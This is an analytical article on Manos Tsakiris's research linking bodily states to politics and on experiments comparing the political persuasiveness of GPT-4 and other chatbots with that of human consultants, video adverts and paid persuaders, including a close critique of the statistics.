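# Manos Tsakiris on the persuasive power of large language models compared with humans

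## Who Manos Tsakiris is and his theory of feelings in politics

Manos Tsakiris, a psychologist at Royal Holloway, University of London, co-wrote *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* with three others, published in 2025. In the experiment, which had 4,955 participants, political messages by GPT-4 were about as persuasive as messages by human experts, and more persuasive on some issues. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text to write and converse.

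Most of Tsakiris's research concerns the body. He studied psychology in Athens, then the philosophy of mental disorder and cognitive neuropsychology in London, and completed a PhD in psychology and cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2006. He joined Royal Holloway the next year and directs its Lab of Action & Body, which studies how bodily states affect people's sense of themselves and their dealings with others. In 2016 he began to lead Body & Image in Arts & Science, a project at the Warburg Institute in London on people's bodily responses to others in a culture full of images. According to his University of Vienna profile page, *Prof. Dr. Manos Tsakiris*, the project began during political upheavals in Europe and the US and turned towards the role of the body in visual politics. Since 2021 he has directed the Centre for the Politics of Feelings, which combines his interests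 in the body and politics.

### Visceral politics, step by step

Manos Tsakiris uses the term "visceral politics" for the two-way influence between bodily states and political behaviour. He proposed the idea in a 2020 article (Tsakiris, 2020). *Visceral Politics* (Tsakiris, Vehar and Tucciarelli, 2021) states it more fully and reports a first experiment.

The argument begins with homeostasis, the body's need to keep its internal state within safe limits. To do this, the brain relies on interoception, the perception of internal states such as heartbeat and breathing. Because correcting problems only after they arise would be a poor way to stay alive, the brain also predicts what the body will need and adjusts in advance, a process called allostasis. Petrova (2026), in *Tuning into your body might protect against the stress of modern politics*, gives the example of someone who eats a snack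 before a long hike instead of waiting to be hungry.

Prediction gets harder when the world is uncertain. People who do not know whether their job, their health insurance or peace will last stay prepared for trouble, which uses energy. If this continues long enough, the repeated arousal wears out the systems that regulate the body. Physiologists call this accumulated wear allostatic load. It leads to poorer health, poorer thinking and less control over emotions, all of which make the next stress harder to handle.

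Tsakiris connects this physiology to politics through the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of emotion. She argues that the brain constructs emotions such as fear and anger by interpreting bodily signals, such as a racing heart, in light of past experience and the emotional concepts a person has learned. People learn many of those concepts from others, including politicians. Tsakiris and colleagues cite a rally at which Donald Trump told his supporters that they were a majority and that they were angry. On this theory, such a statement gives people who feel agitated without knowing why an explanation for the feeling, and can help produce the anger it describes. They predict that people under heavy allostatic load will be more open to such labels, and more open still when the label comes from a politically powerful source.

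Politics and the body affect each other. In surveys led by the political scientist Kevin Smith, which Royal Holloway's *People in tune with their bodies pay a lower health price* summarises, around four in ten US adults called politics a significant source of stress and one in five said they had lost sleep because of it. People who sleep too little are in turn less willing to vote, sign petitions or give to charity. Tsakiris put the starting point more bluntly in *Politics is visceral*, an essay for a general audience: "We live in bodies that feel increasingly unsafe."

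The weakest part of the theory is its claim about whole electorates. The 2021 paper argues that citizens of Western democracies are in a state of allostatic load, citing stress polls, rates of anxiety and depression, and stalled life expectancy. Those figures are compatible with the claim, but none of them measures allostatic load, and most have other possible causes.

### The leader-choice experiment

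The 2021 experiment tested a narrower point: whether a signal from the heart can shift a political choice without the person knowing it.

It relies on pressure sensors in the arteries, called baroreceptors, which fire in a burst after each heartbeat and then stop until the next one. The burst signals to the brain that the heart has just beaten and how strongly. In earlier experiments, people processed frightening images more intensely during the burst. An experimenter can therefore show a picture during the burst (systole), when it coincides with a brief signal of bodily arousal, or between bursts (diastole), when it doesn't. The experimenter doesn't have to frighten participants or make them exercise, and they have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

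The researchers recruited 41 people but excluded two because of a computer failure. The other 39 wore electrodes that picked up the sharp electrical peak of each heartbeat. On each of 90 trials, they saw two computer-generated faces flashing side by side, then had three seconds to choose which person they would vote for in a hypothetical national election. The faces varied in how dominant and how trustworthy they looked. On some trials both faces flashed 200 milliseconds after the electrical peak, when the baroreceptor signal is strongest in the brain. On others they flashed 500 milliseconds after it, when the baroreceptors are quiet. The flashing followed the heartbeat in both conditions, so only its timing within each beat differed.

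The researchers predicted that people would favour less authoritarian-looking leaders at systole. They expected the brain to process the heart's signal as something like anxiety, and anxious people to look for safety in a trustworthy face. Research on French voters after a terrorist attack had found that those who mainly felt fear were less inclined to support the far-right Front National than those who mainly felt anger, although commentators often link fear to support for strongmen.

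That is what they found, on a small scale. They gave each participant a score between 0 and 1, with high values for a preference for dominant, untrustworthy-looking leaders. The average was 0.411 at diastole and 0.391 at systole, a difference of 0.02 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035, p = 0.01). Age, gender, political orientation, anxiety and attitudes to social hierarchy did not account for it. (The manuscript gives the effect in a follow-up model as −0.2, with a confidence interval of −0.04 to −0.01. The estimate lies outside its own interval, so −0.02 is presumably meant.)

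The study had only 39 participants. The shift was about 0.43 standard deviations, measured against the variation between participants, and a sample this small would quite often miss an effect of that size. Small studies that do reach significance tend to overstate the effect, so the true shift may well be smaller than 0.02. The participants also leaned clearly to the left, with a median of 6 on a scale where 7 was the liberal end, so it is unclear whether conservatives would respond in the same way.

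Tsakiris and colleagues did not measure fear, and they concede that timing a picture to systole does not amount to making someone afraid. The effect may have had nothing to do with emotion, because participants may have seen the faces less well at systole. Quanta Magazine reports experiments in which people were more likely to forget words shown at systole, and to miss a faint electric pulse to the finger. The neuroscientist Sarah Garfinkel compares the senses to a seesaw, on which signals from inside the body dampen those from outside. Tsakiris and colleagues reply that people were about equally confident in both conditions, but this is weak support because the difference in confidence was itself close to significance (p = 0.09). The direction of the result is better evidence against this explanation, since poorer perception should make choices more random and pull the scores towards 0.5,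 and the scores at systole moved away from it.

The distinction between fear and anger has some later support. Dolan (2026), in *Anger and fear nudge voters toward different kinds of leader faces*, describes a study in which the two emotions pushed people towards different faces, with similar effects among Republicans and Democrats. The 2021 experiment did not test the most interesting part of the theory, the idea that a label from outside determines which emotion a bodily signal becomes. Its authors list that as future work.

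### Larger studies in 2026

Two recent projects have far bigger samples, at the price of relying on what people report about their own bodies.

Tsakiris is the senior author of *Politics embodied* (Vik, Galvez-Pol and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 992 Americans coloured in outlines of the human body in July 2025. They used red where an emotion increased sensation and blue where it reduced it. They did this for five everyday emotions and for the political versions of those emotions, and some did the political task first. For each political emotion, participants picked an issue that aroused it. The researchers compared the maps point by point, and also combined the size, strength and spread of the coloured areas into one score, "embodied impact".

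| Emotion | Share of the body map that differed between political and everyday versions | Embodied impact of the political version |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28.2% | about the same |
| Anxiety | 3.4% | lower |
| Depression | 100% | lower |
| Disgust | 83.1% | higher |
| Hope | 68.7% | lower |

People felt political disgust less in the stomach and throat than everyday disgust, in a pattern almost exactly like that of anger. Political depression involved much less numbness than everyday depression. Royal Holloway's *Study reveals how we feel political emotions* (2026) describes political depression as more widespread and intense. That description could mislead, because there was more activation but the overall score was lower than for everyday depression.

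People with higher embodied impact for political emotions also took part in politics more, by voting, protesting, signing petitions or campaigning online. Neither their ratings of how strongly they felt nor their body maps for everyday emotions predicted this. Hostility towards the other party was unrelated to embodied impact. Tsakiris said in the university's statement that "these embodied political emotions are what drive democratic engagement", but the data don't establish this, because everything was measured in one session and activists may feel politics in their bodies *because* they are active. Andrea Vik, the lead author, is more careful in Dolan (2026), *You don't just think about politics, you physically feel it*, where she calls it an initial study and says that only research over time can settle which causes which.

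She gives a similar warning about the partisan gap. Democrat-leaning participants reported stronger bodily sensations than Republican-leaning ones for all four negative political emotions, though they did not rate the emotions as more intense. The Democrats had lost the presidency eight months before, but that is unlikely to fully explain the gap, since the same gap appeared for everyday emotions.

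In the other project, Mariana von Mohr and Tsakiris studied whose health suffers from political stress. Petrova describes their three surveys, which covered 632 people after the 2022 midterm elections, 1,050 people at three points around the 2024 presidential election, and 752 people four months after that. The abstract of *Feeling the Body Politic* reports over 2,000 participants, but the 752 had all taken part in the second survey, so the number of different people is closer to 1,700.

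Participants filled in a questionnaire on how much they notice and trust their bodily signals, and reported the physical, emotional, social and behavioural harm politics had done them. Those with higher scores reported less harm of every kind, even after the researchers controlled for party, demographics and people's usual ways of managing emotion. They were also more engaged in politics, so indifference does not explain the result. Among Harris voters who had reported little harm to their health before the election, higher scores were associated with less deterioration afterwards. This association was weaker among those who had been worse off before the election.

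The study is correlational, and its results have a fairly obvious alternative explanation. The traits most closely tied to low harm from politics were trust in one's body and a tendency not to worry about its sensations. People who don't worry about a pounding heart may be less likely to report it as a harm, or to blame politics for it. The study fits the idea that bodily awareness protects people, but testing that idea would require an experiment that trains this awareness.

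### The replication problem

Research on bodies and politics has a poor record. A much-cited 2008 article in *Science* reported that people with conservative views had stronger physiological reactions to threatening or repulsive stimuli, but larger studies later failed to find the pattern. This record raises the question of whether visceral politics will fare any better.

Tsakiris and colleagues raise the problem themselves. They argue that the earlier work looked for a direct correlation between a bodily reaction and an ideology, but that researchers should not expect one if the brain constructs emotions from ambiguous signals, because the same arousal can become fear in one person and anger in another. They propose manipulating the bodily signal and observing what changes. This approach is reasonable, and the leader-choice experiment follows it. But a theory in which arousal can become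 almost any emotion, depending on context, is hard to refute unless they specify the context in advance.

In *Sensitive liberals and unfeeling conservatives?* (2022), Ruisch, Von Mohr, Tsakiris and colleagues predicted that people who sense their own bodies accurately would be more conservative, because they would trust their gut feelings more. A pilot with 100 students had suggested the same, but the main study did not support the prediction. It was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. In the Netherlands, 123 people judged whether tones were in time with their own heartbeat, and their accuracy had no significant relation to their overall ideology. In the US, 299 people counted their heartbeats while a webcam measured their pulse from changes in skin colour, and greater accuracy was weakly associated with liberalism (a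 standardised coefficient of 0.12, p = 0.04). The results also did not support the proposed explanation, since accuracy was unrelated to trust in intuition in both countries.

The authors deserve credit for publishing this result. It also matters for the health-cost study, which used only a questionnaire. The pilot had measured interoception by questionnaire and the main studies by performance, and the two approaches gave results in opposite directions. A person who reports being in tune with their body is not necessarily good at detecting its signals.

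More recent work looks for links that hold only under certain conditions. *The embodied roots of disgust* starts from the failed replications and uses a survey of 632 Americans, apparently the same people as in the first health-cost survey. Dolan (2026), in *Disgust predicts conservative views most strongly in people with low bodily awareness*, reports that the association between disgust and conservatism was strongest in those who pay least attention to their bodies. That would help explain why some studies find the association and others do not. After the 2022 reversal, though, the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

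### What the theory implies for persuasion by machines

Tsakiris does not seem to have said in print how bodily states might affect persuasion by an LLM. The closest he comes is in *Deep fakes* (Tsakiris, 2023), an article about computer-generated faces and what people's failure to recognise them means for behaviour online. What follows is therefore inferred from his theory.

If the theory is right, the effect of a political message should depend on the reader's bodily state as well as on the quality of the argument. The same text should have more effect on someone who is exhausted and on edge than on someone who is rested, especially if it offers readers a name for their agitation ("you are right to be angry"). Since readers interpret their own bodily states, the writer does not need a body, and an LLM could supply the name as well as a politician could.

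A 2023 study by von Mohr, Tsakiris and others gives some indirect support. In two experiments, people judged how trustworthy faces looked, seeing each face at systole or at diastole, then learned of other people's judgements and could change their own. Neuroscience News describes two competing hypotheses, that bodily arousal might make people more confident and so harder to influence, or that it might make them doubt themselves and follow others. Medical Xpress (2023) focuses on the second. The results supported the second hypothesis, as people moved further towards others' judgements on faces they had seen at systole. However, these were snap judgements of strangers' faces, which are very different from opinions on immigration or gun control, and the influence came from other people.

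Trust in the source should matter too, because in the theory a label has more force when it comes from someone with standing. The theory does not settle whether a label from an LLM would have more or less force. Readers who regard an LLM as neutral and well informed might accept its account of how things stand, and of how to feel about them, more readily than a party's, while those who think it has never felt anything might dismiss the same account. An experiment could test this by giving people identical messages, varying the named author, and measuring how stressed the readers were before they began.

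## The experiment comparing GPT-4 with political consultants

The GPT-4 experiment did not measure heartbeat, stress or emotion, and Tsakiris's co-authors did most of the work. According to the authorship statement in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Kobi Hackenburg and Lujain Ibrahim of the Oxford Internet Institute conceived the study, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the paper. Tsakiris and his Royal Holloway colleague Ben Tappin helped develop the method and revised the text, and Tsakiris obtained the funding through a grant to the Centre for the Politics of Feelings. The paper came out in July 2025, but the data are from late 2023.

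The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 persuades people better when it plays a supporter of their own party, and whether it persuades them better than political consultants do. Earlier experiments, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with ordinary people in late 2022. The models' messages raised support for various policies by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and ordinary people's messages did about as well. Consultants are a more relevant comparison because campaigns hire them.

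### Why role-play looked promising

In partisan role-play, a researcher instructs a model to argue using the language and beliefs of a party's supporters without naming the party. Hackenburg and colleagues had in mind covert campaigns like that of the Russian-backed Internet Research Agency, which ran accounts during the 2016 US election that posed as liberal Americans and discouraged other liberals from voting for Hillary Clinton. Nobody had measured how much such impersonation adds to a message's effect.

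Adopting a party's values might make a model more persuasive for two reasons. People are more easily persuaded by those they see as similar to themselves. They also respond to moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of the values of people who would normally oppose it. Stanford News' *New research shows how to make effective political arguments, Stanford sociologist says* (2015) describes an experiment in which conservatives read arguments for same-sex marriage. An argument that gay couples are patriotic Americans persuaded them more than one about fairness and equality. People rarely argue this way unprompted. When the same researchers asked liberals to write something that would convince conservatives, most of the moral content reflected the liberals' own values. A model that can argue from either party's values on request might therefore have an advantage over people.

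Feinberg and Willer (2019) suggest in *Moral reframing* that the technique works because readers find it hard to dismiss an argument based on their own convictions and may also think the writer is on their side. But Feinberg and Willer list several studies with inconsistent results, so role-play was not certain to help.

### How the experiment worked

The sample consisted of 2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats from two online survey platforms. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of nine groups. A control group read nothing. The other eight groups covered four kinds of author (consultants, GPT-4 without role-play, GPT-4 as a Democrat and GPT-4 as a Republican), each arguing either for or against three statements:

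- vaccine mandates are a good response to global pandemics
- elections in the US are rigged
- deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration

Each participant read one message on each issue, in random order. All three messages came from the same kind of author and argued in the same direction, so someone in a "for" group read arguments for vaccine mandates, for the claim that elections are rigged, and for deportations.

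Without role-play, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write an argument of around 187 words that would persuade someone to agree with a position, and to try to pass as human. For role-play, they also told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican and to choose arguments that such a person would find persuasive, even for positions that the party's supporters usually reject. They told it not to reveal the party or refer to liberals or conservatives, because party labels alone can persuade people.

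The human experts were eight people from US political consulting firms with experience in messaging strategy. Their task was to write a message of under 200 words that could persuade a reader to agree with a given position. They produced 18 messages, three for each of the six positions, and GPT-4 produced 54. (The authors count 81 messages in total instead of 72, but their sum includes nine for the control group, which read none.)

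After each message, participants answered four questions on scales from 0 to 100. On elections, for example, they rated how much they agreed that US elections are rigged, that they are mostly fair, and that claiming they are rigged has positive results. They then rated how much they supported the claim overall. They also guessed the author's party. The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, so each effect is a difference in averages between randomly assigned groups. Only 1.4% of participants dropped out before giving an opinion, and the rate did not differ detectably between groups.

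### Role-play added little

The first comparison was between aligned role-play, where GPT-4 played the reader's own party, and misaligned role-play, where it played the other party. Aligned messages were more persuasive by 1.71 points when they supported the three statements (p = 0.112) and by 0.58 points when they opposed them (p = 0.600), but neither difference was statistically significant.

Alignment helped on two of the six positions, both right-leaning. It added 4.26 points to messages arguing that elections are rigged and 3.69 points to messages against vaccine mandates, and both results remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Averaging the published estimates by political lean gives a gain from alignment of about 3.1 points on right-leaning messages and a loss of about 0.8 on left-leaning ones, though these averages are not in the paper. The effect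 of alignment therefore varied across positions despite the overall null result, but three issues are too few to establish a general rule.

Aligned role-play also had no significant overall advantage over GPT-4 without role-play. With role-play, messages supporting the statements were 1.23 points more persuasive (p = 0.258) and messages opposing them were 1.28 points less persuasive (p = 0.244). The only significant gain was 2.55 points, for messages arguing that elections are rigged (p = 0.024), and it was no longer significant after the correction. The paper also reports an effect of similar size, 2.44 points, for messages arguing that elections are *not* rigged, but under its sign convention this means that role-play made those messages less persuasive, though not significantly so.

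Tailoring messages to the reader, a related technique, has also had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which GPT-4's tailored messages were not necessarily more effective than good generic ones.

The authors offer two explanations for the weak effect of role-play. One is that GPT-4 may have misjudged what each party's supporters believe. They note as evidence that readers identified the party it was playing only 46% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because the instructions ruled out obvious party cues and half of the messages argued for positions that the party's supporters tend to reject. For example, a reader would naturally suspect that a message supporting deportations came from a Republican, even if GPT-4 was playing a Democrat well.

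According to the supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, readers thought a Democrat had written the message 51.1% of the time when GPT-4 played a Democrat and 44.8% of the time when it had no assigned role. They thought a Republican had written it 41.6% of the time when GPT-4 played a Republican and 35.4% of the time when it had no role. Role-play raised these shares by only about 6 percentage points. If readers could barely tell the messages apart, their similar effects are not surprising.

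The other explanation is that role-play produced stereotypes. Developers tune models on human ratings of their answers, and this can push a model towards the most common opinion in a group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) found that one tuned model came close to caricaturing liberals, with 99% approval of Joe Biden. A caricature of a Republican could well put real Republicans off. But that model was older than GPT-4, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not check whether their messages were stereotyped. A caricature should also be easy to recognise, which doesn't fit well with the 46%.

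### GPT-4 against the consultants

The differences were larger in the comparison with consultants. Aligned role-play was 4.24 points more persuasive than the consultants in messages supporting the three statements (p < 0.001). In messages opposing them, it was only 1.08 points more persuasive, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.325).

Two of the three statements are right-leaning and the third, on vaccine mandates, is left-leaning, so the "for" and "against" groups each mix left-leaning and right-leaning messages. These averages are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 is better at arguing for things than against them.

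The published estimates show the difference in readers' support for each statement, aligned role-play minus expert. For messages in favour, the estimates are 6.69 (rigged elections), 4.88 (deportations) and 1.15 (vaccine mandates), with an average of 4.24. For messages against, they are 1.58, 1.13 and −5.94, with an average of −1.08. Messages against a statement are meant to lower support, so a negative number for them favours GPT-4. The table groups the estimates by political lean and reverses the sign for messages against, so a positive number always means GPT-4 was more persuasive. The regrouping and its averages are calculated from the published estimates and are not reported in the paper.

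| Position argued | GPT-4's advantage over experts, aligned role-play | GPT-4's advantage over experts, no role-play |
|---|---|---|
| *Right-leaning* | | |
| Elections are rigged | 6.69 | 4.14 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 5.94 | 6.27 |
| **Average** | **5.8** | **4.6** |
| *Left-leaning* | | |
| Elections are not rigged | −1.58 | 0.86 |
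| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.13 | −0.07 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| **Average** | **−0.5** | **0.8** |

GPT-4 had a clear lead on all three right-leaning positions and none on the left-leaning ones. The authors describe the same asymmetry in words.

Comparing the consultants with GPT-4 without role-play is fairer, because aligned role-play matched each text to the reader's party while the consultants had to write for everyone. This comparison showed much the same pattern. But it was not pre-registered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to it before analysing the data, and its result on deportations (p = 0.02) was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

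None of the differences between GPT-4 and the consultants on left-leaning messages was statistically significant, but this does not prove that they were equally persuasive. For aligned role-play on "elections are not rigged", the 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-value runs from about 0.4 points in GPT-4's favour to 3.6 points in the consultants' favour. The paper states at one point that the LLM messages "consistently outperformed" the experts' messages, which is too strong a claim for the left-leaning positions.

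### Where the lead came from

In a supplementary analysis of Democratic readers, GPT-4 playing a Democrat was 12.99 points more persuasive than the consultants when arguing that elections are rigged. It was also 8.43 points more persuasive on deportations and 7.44 points more persuasive against vaccine mandates.

Democrats made up half of the sample, so these figures allow a rough estimate of GPT-4's lead among Republicans. On rigged elections, the lead was 12.99 points among Democrats and 6.69 overall, which implies about 0.4 among Republicans. The same calculation gives about 1.3 points among Republicans on deportations and 4.4 on vaccine mandates. Much of GPT-4's lead on right-leaning messages therefore came from moving Democrats further to the right than the consultants did.

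Role-play seems to have contributed. On rigged elections, GPT-4 with role-play was 3.71 points more persuasive among Democrats than GPT-4 without it. Moral reframing predicts this, since the readers were getting an unwelcome claim in their own party's terms. But most of the 12.99-point lead over the consultants did not depend on role-play, because GPT-4 without it must have beaten them by about 9.3 points.

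It is less clear what these Democrats came to believe, because the survey did not ask how elections were rigged. A Democrat might think they are rigged through gerrymandering or voter suppression, so higher agreement among Democrats does not necessarily mean more belief in Donald Trump's claims of a stolen election.

### The consultants were all Democrats

All the consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservative ones. GPT-4 beat them only when they argued against their own side, so they may have done this poorly.

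Hackenburg and colleagues reply that the consultants do not appear to have put in less effort. Their right-leaning messages averaged 184 words and their left-leaning ones 188, while GPT-4's averaged between 171 and 174. This rules out consultants who wrote only a couple of sentences, but not much else. Lees, Todd and Barranti (2023), in *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, found systematic differences in how persuasive readers rated different people's arguments, even after controlling for length. Those writers were not professionals, and ratings are not the same as changed opinions, but the finding suggests that word count is a poor measure of quality. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the consultants may have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe, and that conservative consultants might have matched GPT-4.

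Evidence on whether partisans can write convincingly for the other side is mixed. In an experiment reported in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Democrats wrote short statements explaining why they were Republicans, and Republican readers could not tell them from real ones. But partisans in *The straw man effect* (2022) had only a limited ability to reproduce their opponents' arguments about Obamacare, and the politically sophisticated were no better at it. Neither study measured persuasion, though the second task is closer to the consultants' because it involved arguments about a policy rather than a statement of identity.

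The consultants' right-leaning messages may have fallen behind GPT-4's because they sounded Republican. The gap was widest among Democratic readers, whom Democratic consultants should understand well. Perhaps the consultants wrote what they imagined a Republican would say, which would do little to persuade Democrats. Across all positions, readers attributed 42.4% of the consultants' messages to Republicans, compared with 35.4% of GPT-4's messages without role-play. This explanation is speculative, but the messages are public and anyone could check them.

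The authors' better reply is that GPT-4 matched the consultants even on left-leaning messages, where the consultants were arguing for their own side. The consultants' politics cannot easily explain this result, which supports the claim that GPT-4 was about as persuasive as they were. The stronger claim, that GPT-4 was *more* persuasive, rests entirely on the right-leaning messages, and testing it properly would require Republican consultants.

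Ceiling effects make the parity between GPT-4 and the consultants harder to interpret. If most readers already accept that elections are fair, a brilliant message and a mediocre one will both move them very little, so their writers will look equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues say that ceiling effects may have made their estimates too small, but the same problem could also have contributed to the asymmetry, because Democrats had the most room to move on right-leaning positions. A later study led by Hackenburg, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), used ten issues on which both parties' average views were moderate, partly to avoid this.

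### Other limits

The consultants each worked alone, writing a single paragraph of 8 to 12 sentences on request. Political professionals are more used to writing slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals, and they often work in teams for weeks or months. The experiment therefore did not compare GPT-4 with the best that a campaign can produce.

It is also unclear how much more persuasive consultants are than ordinary people. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that political professionals were no better than laypeople at predicting which of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues would work. Writing a message is a different skill from judging one, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating consultants as experts in persuasion.

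The small number of messages is a bigger problem than the number of participants. Nearly 5,000 people took part, but each kind of author had only three messages per position, so one poor text would make up a third of the consultants' result on that position. The authors describe statistical models that allow for variation within and between participants, but don't mention variation between messages. If the models didn't allow for it, the p-values reflect how sure we can be about these particular texts, and overstate how sure we can be about GPT-4 and consultants in general.

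The experiment also tested only one model, with one prompt for each condition, and the authors note that small changes in wording might have altered the messages. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that persuasiveness also varies between newer models. Participants gave their opinions immediately after reading and the researchers did not contact them again, so the experiment could not measure how long the effects lasted.

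The paper argues that a real campaign could get more out of GPT-4 than the experiment did by testing many versions of a message and appealing openly to party identity. That is probably true, but consultants could use the same methods.

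## What the authors concluded and what later experiments found

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim, Tappin and Tsakiris report that telling an LLM to play a partisan adds little to its persuasiveness, "contrary to popular concern". But they worry about who will use LLMs. They write that automated tools had mostly appealed to fringe and extremist groups, which may lack access to communication experts. If GPT-4 can match professional consultants, established parties have a reason to adopt it too.

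The reassurance is limited because GPT-4 was already about as persuasive as the consultants without role-play, so a covert campaign would lose little by leaving out the impersonation. The authors also point out that an influence operation may have other aims they did not test, such as passing as a genuine member of a group.

The researchers are more cautious about the worrying conclusion in their discussion than in their abstract. In the discussion, they leave it to future research to determine whether LLMs can rival experts or whether the task did not suit the consultants.

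They also thought that real effects could be larger than the ones they measured, because a campaign could refine its messages and use open party cues. Another reason was that they had deliberately chosen polarised issues, and people might be easier to persuade on less polarised ones.

Finally, they asked for more evaluations of LLMs with human participants, citing a finding that only 9.1% of evaluations of ethical and social risks covered people's interactions with a model. Hackenburg and Tappin have since run several very large experiments of this kind, without Tsakiris.

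### How later papers describe the result

Some later papers report the main result without its caveats. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* says in one sentence that GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as consultants' and often more effective on right-leaning issues. This is accurate but omits that all the consultants were Democrats. A reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 is especially good at conservative arguments, when the consultants may have been bad at them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, cite the experiment without details in a long list of studies showing that AI can change people's minds.

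Hackenburg himself seems to put limited weight on the comparison with consultants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) begin by saying that nobody knows whether AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, and they don't mention the consultants at that point. This seems right, since 18 messages by eight Democrats could not have settled the question.

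### Chatbots against campaign videos

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a study from Yale University, compared a chatbot with the kind of video that campaigns show to voters. The topic was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that US states charge their own residents. Some of the 5,198 participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing in favour, some discussed the policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

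A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign adverts. The chatbot was again no more persuasive, and the adverts did slightly better on the five-point scale, by 0.06 points (p = 0.018).

Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on 12,988 people in August 2025. On college fees, the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. (These figures count supporters, so they are not comparable with effects on a scale from 0 to 100.)

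The evidence on their other issue, the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the video's effect from their 2025 study and reweighted it to match the new participants, which reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, higher than either figure.

The change since the first study may be due to the chatbots writing more and to different prompts, as well as to better models. The median chatbot produced fewer than 300 words per conversation in the 2025 study and 614 in August 2025.

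In November 2025 the researchers tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 6,157 people, this time without a human comparison. Every model had a larger effect when it argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. Each participant was paired with a chatbot that opposed their existing view, so the difference may come from the participants rather than the models. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that LLMs are especially good at making right-leaning arguments.

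### Chatbots against people paid to persuade

Human persuaders in earlier experiments often had little reason to try hard. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and many colleagues, including Tappin, paid human persuaders for success. Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and were rewarded for accuracy. A persuader chatted with them and tried to steer them towards an answer, which was sometimes wrong.

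When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, participants chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy was 62.4% on questions where a human tried to mislead participants, and 55.1% where Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was better at misleading people.

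Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz, mainly because people grew more resistant to its wrong answers. Repeated use might therefore make chatbots less persuasive. But people often know the answer to a quiz question, and they have fewer chances to notice when a chatbot arguing about immigration is wrong.

The experiment did not measure political opinions, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 could replace a consultant. It does show that paying people to persuade is not enough to make them as persuasive as an LLM.

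### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared LLMs with each other instead of with people. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

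The researchers first compared conversations with static 200-word messages. A message by GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 2.9 points more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. With both models, a single message achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

They then varied the models, their instructions and their post-training, which is any training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. In one post-training method, a second model, called a reward model, scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn for predicted persuasiveness and selected the highest-scoring one.

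| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Reward model, added to open-source models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, added to leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

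These results support the reassuring half of the GPT-4 paper. Partisan role-play relies partly on moral reframing, and models told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than models given the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped only slightly. The reward model is less reassuring, because it made a small open-source model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without relying on a large company or being bound by its safeguards.

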